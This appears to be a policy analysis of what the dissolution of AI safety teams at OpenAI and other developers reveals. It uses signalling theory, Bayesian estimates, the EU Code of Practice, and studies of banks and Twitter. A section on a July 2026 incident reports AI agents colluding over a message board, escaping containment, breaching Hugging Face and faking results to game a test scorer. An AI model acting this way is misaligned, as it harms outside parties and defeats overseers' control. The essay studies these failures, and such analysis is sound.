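|---|---|---|---|
| Can only advise | 3 | 3 | Both |
| Can stop a release | 5 | 15 | Only the careful company |

Outsiders learn little from the announcement of a new team unless they know what the team can do. Platformer notes that Altman named the leader of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team on the day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her surprise departure. The timing may have been a coincidence, but a company might want good news on such a day whether or not it plans to listen to the new team.

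*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applies signalling theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It divides them into four types, which can be adapted to safety teams as follows:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power.
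- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example to build testing facilities.
- Installment costs come later and may continue for years, like the chips a research team needs every quarter.
- Reducible costs are paid up front but can be recovered over time. Research that makes models easier to interpret might also improve the company's products.

The public mostly sees the promise, and a promise binds a company only if somebody will punish it for breaking its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses two further problems. The paper is about how the United States could reassure rival countries, but both problems apply to companies too. The first is that a sacrifice that looks large today may look trivial once the company has become much richer or more powerful. The second, which the paper calls "type shift", is that a signal is evidence of what the company wants now,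 but its leaders may later change their aims or lose their jobs.

OpenAI's pledge had both weaknesses. The promised amount became a smaller share of the company's chips as its supply grew, and Sutskever lost his influence within months. Even if everyone involved was sincere in 2023, the promise was limited evidence of what OpenAI would do in 2024.

### What it costs to end a team

Ending a team costs little money if its members move to other jobs in the company. The company suffers more from bad publicity, the departure of researchers who cared about the work, and the embarrassment of a broken promise. A company that accepts this harm presumably had a reason it thought was worth it, but outsiders can't infer the reason from the harm. The company can also avoid some of the harm by saying nothing, as OpenAI did when it twice changed the head of Preparedness.

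A company that dissolves a safety team usually doesn't mean to send a signal, and might prefer that nobody noticed. CSET points out that not all signals are intentional. Unintentional signals have an advantage over announcements because the company didn't design them to make a good impression.

That advantage shrinks once outsiders start watching for it. Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can change, from indices such as age, which they can't. A safety team is a signal by that definition, since managers can keep or close it as they like. If journalists treat every closure as a scandal, a company that has lost interest in safety can keep the team's name and web page while cutting its computing budget. The team's survival is then poor evidence that the company still values its work, and companies that reorganise openly look worse than those that keep a team but neglect it.

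### Six explanations and what each predicts

A developer might end a safety team because safety has become a lower priority, but there are at least five other plausible reasons. Different reasons would lead to different developments in the following months.

| Explanation | What an outsider would expect to see next |
|---|---|
| Safety has lost priority | Less staff time and computing power for the same work anywhere in the company, shorter tests, and departures by people who independently give similar reasons |
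| The company is integrating safety into product teams | The same people doing similar work under new managers, and the usual tests accompanying new models |
| The project finished or failed | A final set of results, or a new project that tries a different method |
| Key people left | A closure soon after the departures, attempts to hire replacements, and little change in other safety teams |
| The company is cutting costs | Cuts of similar depth in unrelated departments, with jobs disappearing instead of moving |
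| The company reorganises often | Other teams opening, merging and closing at much the same rate, and safety work reappearing under new names |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Superalignment had lost Sutskever and Leike, and its staff moved into the wider research arm, so both the loss of key people and integration fit. Completion doesn't fit, because the team closed ten months into a four-year project. Leike resigned partly because he thought safety had lost priority, so his departure may have been a consequence of lower priority and isn't a wholly separate explanation.

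Cost-cutting raises a similar difficulty. If a company cuts every department by 5%, a 5% cut in safety staff shows little about its priorities. If it cuts safety staff by half and everyone else by 5%, managers have decided that safety matters less than what they kept, even if they call the cut a saving.

OpenAI was likely to reorganise in some way in the summer of 2026, whatever it thought about safety. It was preparing for its stock market listing and had shut down Sora, its video app. Twelve executives had left that year by Business Insider's count, according to The Next Web. A change to Preparedness was therefore less surprising than it would have been at a stable company, but the same commercial pressure could also have made safety a lower priority.

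In the first few weeks, the possible explanations for a safety team's closure are hard to tell apart. Staff who move to a product team might keep testing for dangerous capabilities or spend their time on product features, and the announcement will probably read the same either way. The names on later safety papers and the tests published with the next model are more useful evidence.

### How much one dissolution should change an estimate

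Suppose that 30 out of 100 companies have given safety a lower priority, and that 60% of those 30 dissolve a safety team. Of the other 70, 30% also dissolve one, but for more innocent reasons. That makes 18 dissolutions in the first group and 21 in the second. An outsider who knows only that one of the 100 companies has dissolved its team should put the probability that the company has given safety a lower priority at 18 out of 39, or about 46%.

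The calculation can be written with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (30 ÷ 70) × 2 ≈ 0.86

Odds of 0.86 to 1 equal a probability of 46%. The dissolution raises the estimate by 16 percentage points but leaves it below 50%.

Suppose the same company dissolves three teams. If the three events are independent, each multiplies the odds by 2, and the probability rises to 77%. But events at one company under the same leaders probably aren't independent. If OpenAI simply reorganises a lot, that habit could explain all three of its acknowledged dissolutions, and someone who knew about the habit after the first would have expected more. If the second and third events each multiply the odds by only 1.2, the three together multiply them by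 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.88, and the probability rises to 55%.

The starting estimate matters as much as the number of teams:

| Starting probability | After one dissolution | After three with a shared cause | After three independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 24% | 47% |
| 30% | 46% | 55% | 77% |
| 50% | 67% | 74% | 89% |

All these inputs are invented, and nobody has good data on how often companies dissolve safety teams for each reason. The calculation is still useful for showing where two people disagree. Someone who thinks AI companies rearrange teams constantly might put the chance of an innocent dissolution at 50% instead of 30%. The ratio then falls to 1.2, and one dissolution raises the estimate only from 30% to 34%.

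The reported dissolution of the Preparedness team is disputed and may not have happened, so it should count for less than the three confirmed dissolutions. The type of team also matters, since closing a group of mission advisers does not remove any tests from the release process.

Later evidence can cancel the first impression. Suppose the company publishes its usual dangerous-capability tests with the next model, and the outsider thinks this is half as likely if safety has lost priority as if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, which lowers the estimate from 46% back to 30%.

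### The news shows only some of the changes

Journalists report the end of a named team, particularly when a well-known researcher resigns. They rarely report individual hires, or gradual departures that go unfilled. Suppose a company closes a ten-person safety team and hires 15 safety researchers one at a time. Someone following the news would see a loss of ten, although the company had a net gain of five. Another company might lose 20 safety researchers one by one without any news coverage.

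A further bias comes from watching many companies at once. Suppose ten companies have safety teams, none has lowered its priorities, and each independently has the 30% chance of dissolving a team used above. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If all ten had made safety a lower priority, the probability would be above 99.9%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.03, so the news that "an AI company has dissolved its safety team" is very weak evidence about the industry. It is better evidence if it concerns a particular company that the outsider was already watching, or if the outsider counts how many of the ten have dissolved their teams.

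A company also can't dissolve a team it never had. OpenAI gets more headlines about dissolved safety teams than most developers partly because it created more named teams, announced them publicly and employs people who talk to reporters. A developer that has never said who does its safety work will get no such headlines, however little of that work it does. Comparing companies by the number of dissolutions could therefore make those that did the least safety work to begin with look better.

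### Better evidence, in order

Evidence about a company's priorities is more useful if it concerns something that directly affects releases and would be hard to fake. By that standard, a reasonable ranking, from most to least useful, is authority to stop a release, reporting line, computing power and budget, headcount over time, testing time, published evaluations, and corroborated testimony.

Authority comes first because a large team that managers can ignore may change nothing. Under OpenAI's published framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which company leaders can "approve or reject". A board committee oversees those decisions. The Preparedness team had no veto under these rules, but breaking it up might still have made the recommendations worse. The most convincing evidence of authority would be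 a case where somebody used it. OpenAI slowed down its next model in August 2026 because of the model's cyber capabilities, but The Next Web notes that the company hasn't said who made that decision.

The reporting line affects what happens when safety and a launch date conflict. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive responsible for both research and safety, as Stan reported. An executive in that role can change a model's training early, but also has a reason to want the research to succeed. If the safety staff reported to someone with no products to ship, their warnings would be less likely to stop with a manager who had an interest in ignoring them. The reporting line is weaker evidence than formal authority because a good manager can make an awkward structure work.

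The computing power and money a company spends on safety show what it is willing to give up, since a chip used for a safety experiment can't also serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that computing power is measurable and that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or runs one. It is much harder to tell whether the job is safety research. An experiment on making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety or as product development, and legitimate safety research can make models more capable. A company could therefore relabel existing work to meet a target, such as the one-third of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 for safety and ethical use, or OpenAI's own 20%.

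Headcount is easier to understand but easier to inflate. A company can count privacy engineers, content moderators and alignment researchers together, so a single figure means little without its definition. If the company reported headcount every six months using the same definition, outsiders could see whether the work was growing and whether it kept pace with the rest of the company. They should also look at experience, because replacing five senior evaluators with five new graduates leaves headcount unchanged.

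Testing time is the number of days between evaluators getting a nearly final model and the company deciding to release it. A short period limits what testers can find and leaves little time to fix it. But a fast, well-prepared team may learn more in a week than a poor one does in a month, and testing time measures only one kind of safety work. Someone interested mainly in the next release might reasonably consider it more informative than headcount.

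Published evaluations are among the few items on the list that anyone can read, but the company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. If a developer drops a test it used for earlier models and doesn't explain why, that is worth noticing. A long report doesn't necessarily mean the work was careful.

Testimony comes last because outsiders often can't check it, although a good witness may be the only source for everything higher on the list. Kahn's account of Superalignment's computing budget is fairly strong evidence, because his sources agreed on a specific shortage that OpenAI could have rebutted with a number. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 is harder to use as evidence. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only orally and without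 details. He believes the company really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replies that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter, that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. A company would probably be vague about its reasons whether it was punishing critics or protecting confidential information, so the vagueness does little to show which account is right. The three researchers corroborate one another, but they lost their jobs together and have the same interest in the outcome. A document, or a witness with nothing at stake, would be better evidence than another statement from either side.

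Unfortunately, the evidence near the bottom of this list is the easiest for outsiders to get. They can read evaluations and interviews, but companies rarely publish budgets or records of who overruled whom.

### Separate teams and embedded staff

Members of a separate safety team can disagree with product managers who have no say over their bonuses and promotions. The team can apply one standard to every model and notice when two moderate risks combine into a serious one. The Next Web worried mainly that dividing OpenAI's Preparedness work would leave no single team with a view of all the risks. Regulators, journalists and other employees can also hold a named team responsible.

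The argument for embedded staff is that separate teams often get involved too late. By the time a reviewer outside the training team receives a finished model, the company has chosen the training data and spent the money, and may have told customers when to expect the model. Someone on the training team could have asked months earlier to leave out a dangerous set of documents. The Next Web also concedes that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings instead of acting on them, and that many security organisations have moved specialists closer to the engineers for this reason.

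Whether safety staff should work in a separate team or within product groups depends partly on what they do. Staff who adjust filters or investigate abuse need to know the product well. Alignment researchers may need to work closely with the people training models for their methods to be used. Independence matters most for the people who judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, because an honest answer can set their colleagues' work back by months. Moving those evaluators into a product group is therefore more worrying than moving a researcher who designs training methods, even though news reports might describe both moves as dissolving a safety team.

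A company can both make product and research managers responsible for reducing the risks they create and have someone outside those departments check their work. If it keeps that independent check, it may lose little by dissolving a central safety team. But if the same managers build the model, assess it and decide whether it is ready, the company has lost the independence that justified a separate team.

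### Making safety staffing checkable

The European Union's rules take the mixed approach. The safety chapter of its code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for companies that sign it to divide responsibility for systemic risk among several levels of the organisation. Measure 8.1 describes one arrangement that is presumed sufficient. Senior managers in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks from their work. At least one other senior executive supports and monitors the management of those risks, including risk assessments, and "must not also be responsible" for core activities such as research and product development. A board committee or similar body oversees them all, with help from an auditor.

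OpenAI's combined post of vice president of research and safety doesn't look like the independent monitoring role described in the code. That doesn't show a breach, because another OpenAI executive may do the monitoring, and a company can satisfy the measure with a different arrangement if it suits its structure. An outsider who knew which executive did the monitoring could check whether that person also ran research.

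Measure 8.2 requires companies to ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" to the people responsible for managing those risks. The resources include staff, money, access to information, and computing power. The measure sets no minimum and doesn't require a separate safety team, so a company could dissolve its team and still comply if whoever took over the work had enough of each of these resources.

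The measure doesn't require companies to publish the figures either. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of key risk management decisions and must be able to show them to the EU's AI Office on request. These could plausibly include decisions about safety budgets and staffing, although the text doesn't name them. Under Measure 10.2, companies only have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, where necessary, and can remove sensitive commercial information. So a regulator may be able to find out whether a dissolved team's work still has enough people, even when journalists and researchers can't.

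The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't on the list. They still have to follow the AI Act where it applies to them, but they haven't accepted the code's rules on responsibilities and resources.

Companies could voluntarily disclose more. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has separate sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate evaluation resources, and resources for the people responsible for risk. A developer could add figures to such sections twice a year, covering full-time staff by type of safety work, their share of computing power, the days spent testing each major model, and how often leaders rejected a safety recommendation.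 If a team then closed, readers could see whether its staff and computing power had moved to similar work.

Publishing these numbers would create new incentives to relabel staff and experiments, so an auditor would need to check a sample. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* also warns that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. Exact details of who guards the weights could help a thief, but totals for each type of work would be much less risky.

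Staff can correct misleading figures only if they can speak safely. Under Measure 8.3 of the code, signatories should promote a "healthy risk culture". Examples of what would indicate one include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Retaliation includes dismissal and negative evaluations. The code doesn't make each of these examples a separate duty.

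The protection is also clearest for someone who goes to a public authority. The wording includes "publishing" information, but it's uncertain how far that would help an employee who talks to a newspaper or to a private evaluator such as METR. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI concerns that kind of contact. Wang, who lost her job at the same time, said remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. If she is right, silence from OpenAI's employees is weaker evidence that they are satisfied, because they may also be keeping quiet out of fear.

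Independent assessors inside a company would depend less on employees taking that risk. OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it was finalising contracts with such assessors and would announce details within weeks. The contracts would be better evidence of its intentions than the promise, particularly if they gave the assessors access to staffing and computing records and allowed them to publish their findings without OpenAI's approval.

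## Do cuts in safety staff predict weaker safety conduct?

There is too little evidence to tell. Since it began closing safety teams, OpenAI has missed serious warnings but has also held back models it had concerns about. Anthropic kept several safety teams but weakened one of its main safety promises. Studies of banks and social media have better data and give some support to the idea that safety staff matter.

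In most of its changes, OpenAI moved safety staff to other teams instead of dismissing them. These changes therefore show more about what happens after a company breaks up a team than about what happens when it has fewer safety staff.

### OpenAI's testing in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that this description was unfair and that its practices were still rigorous. That month it also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

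These events came 11 months after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and six months after it dissolved AGI Readiness. The timing fits the theory that losing safety teams leads to weaker testing, but neither team was responsible for testing models before release. Preparedness did have that kind of role, and by April 2025 it had lost its leader and handed much of its work to others. But the shorter tests may have started before those changes, and pressure to release models faster could have caused both.

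OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for risky subjects such as bioengineering. OpenAI still ran that kind of test on gpt-oss before releasing it four months later, although its new policy didn't require it. In that case, a weaker written commitment didn't lead to weaker conduct.

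### The July 2026 attack

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test of OpenAI's own models. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the problems were so hard that the people who built the test suspected they were impossible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task and a lot of time to work on it. (An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as running code, over many steps.)

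The agents used Artifactory, a service for storing software, as a message board, and later exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent found login credentials for Hugging Face and designed a malicious dataset that made the company's server return unrelated files. Hundreds of other agents were using the method within hours.

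The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, but they lacked a way to make the scorer accept those answers. Early news reports had said instead that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

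OpenAI's training may have encouraged this behavior. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and got credit for completing the task.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw agents going online without permission and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the board, but the people on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

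### The order of events in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see agents using the message board and going online without permission |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigate an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 10 July | Wired reports that OpenAI's safety teams will report to a research executive and that the head of safety systems is leaving |
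| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands Preparedness, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it |
| 7 August | OpenAI says its next model, Astra, may have reached its Critical level for cyber capability |

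The reported end of Preparedness can't have caused the attack, because it came more than two weeks after the attack peaked. The July reorganisation is also an unlikely cause, because Wired reported it weeks after staff had missed the warnings. Disruption inside the company could still have begun before that report.

Causation could also run the other way. A company that has just had a serious safety failure may reorganise its safety staff in response. If companies often do this, reorganisations and failures will occur close together even when the reorganisations do no harm.

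The earlier changes at OpenAI are harder to rule out as a factor. By 2025 the company had spread its preparedness work over several teams, and The Next Web describes the breakout as the kind of event that Preparedness existed to anticipate. A central team with more authority might have insisted on stopping the evaluation in June. But assessing what a model can do is different from monitoring the network it runs on, and on-call responders judged the June alert. An investigator would need to know how many alerts those responders handled, what training they had, and whether they could have reached someone with the authority to stop the test.

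METR and Redwood couldn't have found this out. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and the decision on 27 June. OpenAI also set the terms of their work and had the researchers in its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI's own report for the period that matters most to the staffing question.

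### What OpenAI did afterwards

If breaking up Preparedness had made OpenAI careless, its next decisions should have been less cautious. Most of them look more cautious.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, its first model to reach that level. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, that model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions.

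Shelving a nearly finished model is evidence that a company takes safety seriously, because the company gives up a product it has already invested in. The Critical rating is weaker evidence, since OpenAI began a limited release of Astra two days later, though it restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

These decisions also came when carelessness would have been unusually damaging to OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had received a subpoena about the attack from Alabama's attorney general. Even a company that had lost interest in safety might have slowed down then. A similar decision made when no regulator or reporter was paying attention would be a better test.

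The former Preparedness staff apparently kept their jobs and may have contributed to the August decision. If so, the episode shows that their work can survive a reorganisation, but not what would have happened if the company had dismissed them.

### Anthropic's weaker pledge and test breaches

Anthropic is useful for testing the opposite inference, that a company with many safety staff will act safely. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had teams for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and red-teaming (attacking its own models to find weaknesses), but it didn't give a headcount.

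In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The earlier version committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

One defense of the change is that a careful company's pause may do little for safety if less careful companies continue. But the old pledge was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company, and a pause would hurt most in a race with close competitors.

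Anthropic also failed to contain its models. On 30 July it disclosed that three models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests dated back to April. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems. The Indian Express describes the incidents at both companies as smaller than OpenAI's.

In May, before any of these disclosures, METR documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped from test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that study. The problem is evidently not confined to companies that have dissolved safety teams.

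These incidents don't show that safety teams are useless either, because a company with more safety staff probably runs more tests, checks more logs and finds more of its own failures. Suppose two companies each have ten breaches, and one has enough investigators to find eight while the other finds two. If both report everything they find, the company that investigates more will appear to have had four times as many breaches.

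Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These companies have quite different records on safety teams, so competition explains their shared retreat better than staffing does.

### What safety ratings show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed public comparison of developers. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

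The table compares the latest grades with those of the previous edition, from December 2025. The numerical scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Several teams, no headcount given |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Closed Mission Alignment and hired a new head of Preparedness |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | No headcount given |
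| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Named teams, no headcount given |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | "10+" technical staff |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | Didn't answer the survey |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | Lost the cofounder who led AI safety; didn't answer the survey |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | Didn't answer the survey |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | Didn't answer the survey |

OpenAI and xAI both lost safety staff and both got lower grades, but this is weak evidence that staff cuts predict weaker conduct. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so a slightly different judgement by one reviewer could have earned it that grade. Mission Alignment, the team it closed in that period, didn't test models. The new edition also has an extra reviewer and two new indicators, on military use and serious incidents, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct didn't.

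xAI's fall is larger, but it is partly circular as evidence. The institute found no sign of "a meaningful safety team" there and urged the company to build one. If reviewers lower a company's grade because it has few safety staff, the grade can't then show that having few safety staff leads to worse conduct. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time, which left the reviewers with less information in its favor.

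Anthropic's grade didn't change, although the reviewers wanted the company to reverse its retreat on pausing. An overall average can hide one important change if a company does well elsewhere, and Anthropic came first in five of the six areas.

The index depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute says it can't independently verify their claims. In its survey answers, for example, OpenAI described a monitoring system that reviewed the full records of its standard internal coding agents and alerted staff to suspicious actions. Weeks later, other agents in its research environment attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI realising. The answer may have been accurate about the agents it covered, but a reader could easily have overestimated the company's monitoring as a whole.

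The reviewers did identify a related weakness before the attack. They advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using models broadly inside the company, rather than afterwards, and to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Specific criticisms like these may be more useful to an outsider than the grades.

Mistral, a French company that publishes open models, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection may have some merit for particular indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

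### Risk managers at US banks

Banks offer a better test of whether internal watchdogs matter, because there are many banks and they publish their losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied 74 large US bank holding companies and built an index of how much standing each gave its risk managers. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and among its best-paid staff, and if its board's risk committee was experienced and met often.

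Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better operating results during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

The main confounder is a bank's attitude to risk. Cautious directors might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would get credit for the directors' caution. Using the score from a year earlier helps establish the order of events but doesn't remove this problem, since a cautious board may stay cautious for years.

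The study also measured authority, pay and experience instead of headcount, so a bank could dismiss half its risk analysts without changing its score much. The closest equivalent at AI companies is therefore evaluators who have the power to delay a release. Closing Mission Alignment, which had no such power, would barely change a company's score on a similar index.

Banks had decades of experience with bad loans, and regulators collected data on them. AI developers are trying to prevent some harms that have never happened, so their evaluators may be less able to recognise a dangerous model, even if they have the authority to stop it.

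### Content moderation at Twitter

Twitter is a closer match in one respect, because its cuts were deep and sudden. Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half its employees a week later. X told Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that by the end of May 2023 its trust and safety staff worldwide had fallen by 30% and the number of engineers working on safety by 80%. X took 20% longer than before the purchase to respond to user reports of hateful posts, and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful private messages.

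Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, estimated how many English-language posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023 contained hate speech. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after Musk bought the company than in the months before, and the number of likes on hateful posts doubled. Musk had claimed in November 2022 that views of hate speech had fallen by a third, but views are a different measure, and only the company had full data on them.

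The rise in hate speech began just before Musk took over, so his staff cuts can't explain how it started, though they might help explain why it lasted. X also restored many banned accounts and relaxed some of its rules, and the change of owner may have attracted users who wanted to post such material. Hickey and colleagues say they can't attribute the increase to any particular policy.

The slower responses are better evidence about staffing, since fewer reviewers will take longer to get through reports unless software does more of the work. The same reasoning applies to teams at AI companies that investigate misuse on a hosted service. It applies much less to alignment researchers, whose absence might not affect a product for years.

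### What a proper test would need

AI companies provide five reasonably clear cases: three at OpenAI, one at Microsoft and one at Google. Preparedness would be a sixth if OpenAI's denial turned out to be wrong. The teams did such different work that these cases aren't examples of the same thing.

An invented example shows how little such numbers can establish. Suppose five companies cut their safety teams and four of them later have a serious failure, compared with one of five companies that made no cuts. This looks like a strong pattern. But if cuts made no difference, and five of the ten companies were going to have a failure anyway, a split at least this unfavorable to the companies that made cuts would still occur about 10% of the time:

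(25 + 1) ÷ 252 ≈ 0.10

If cuts raised the chance of a failure from 30% to 60%, a study would need roughly 40 independent cases with cuts and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There aren't 80 large AI developers. Researchers could follow each company over several years, but years at the same company aren't fully independent.

A study would also have to allow for the fact that models are becoming more capable everywhere. One approach is to compare changes instead of levels:

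effect of cuts = change at companies that made cuts − change at similar companies that didn't

Suppose breaches rise from 4 to 9 per million hours of agent activity at companies that cut safety staff, and from 4 to 7 at the others. The estimated effect of the cuts is 5 − 3, or 2 additional breaches per million hours. Someone who looked only at the first group would attribute the whole increase of 5 to the cuts. This comparison assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the cuts, so researchers would need figures from well before the cuts to check whether the trends matched then.

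Developers don't publish most of the data needed to answer this question. Researchers would need regular counts of safety staff by type of work, a record of who could stop a test or a release, the number of hours that agents ran, and a common definition of a breach. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Such investigations would help to show whether an incident came from a staffing failure or a fault in training.

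Careful companies find more of their own failures, which makes failure counts hard to compare between companies, even with better logs. Outside testers could avoid this problem by staging the same harmless breach at every company and timing how long staff took to notice and stop it. OpenAI took a week after the attack peaked to learn that its agents were responsible, but nobody knows whether that is slow for the industry.

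Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained to The Indian Express that reporting AI incidents is still voluntary in the United States. Mandatory reporting would give researchers more complete counts of failures, but they would still need staffing records to find out whether cuts in safety staff were related to those failures.

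## Does safety staffing matter more when a company publishes weights?

Staff who test a model before release probably matter more when a company publishes weights, because the company gives up most of its later chances to correct what they miss. Staff who monitor users matter less, since they can do far more when the model is closed. Meta has both broken up safety teams and published weights, but its cuts and its open releases haven't followed the same pattern.

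### Four combinations of release and review

| Release and internal review | Errors caught before release | Errors caught afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, strong | Evaluators find most serious errors, and the company fixes them or holds the model back | Enforcement staff, users and outside testers notice some of the rest, and the company corrects the model for everyone |
| Closed, weak | Evaluators miss more | The same people may notice, often after someone has exploited the error, and the company can still correct the model for everyone |
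| Open, strong | Evaluators also test altered versions, and the company can withhold the weights | Outsiders find some of the rest, but a correction reaches only people who choose to install it |
| Open, weak | Evaluators may never test an altered version | Outsiders and attackers start looking at the same time, and nobody can correct every copy |

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, a closed model, because it flattered users, an error the company caught only after release. If the weights had been public, anyone who liked the flattery could have kept using that version.

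OpenAI's gpt-oss is closer to the third row. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have tested privately, so an outsider can't tell whether their releases belong in the third row or the fourth.

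### How much more a cut could cost

Take a model with ten serious flaws. Internal review catches a share r of them before release, and the developer corrects a share s of the rest afterwards, before they do much harm. The number left is:

10 × (1 − r) × (1 − s)

In this invented example, a strong review catches 80% of the flaws and a weak one catches 50%. The closed developer later corrects 70% of the flaws its review missed, but the open developer corrects only 10%, because people who want a dangerous ability keep the old copy of the model.

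| Release | Flaws left after a strong review | Flaws left after a weak review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Open | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

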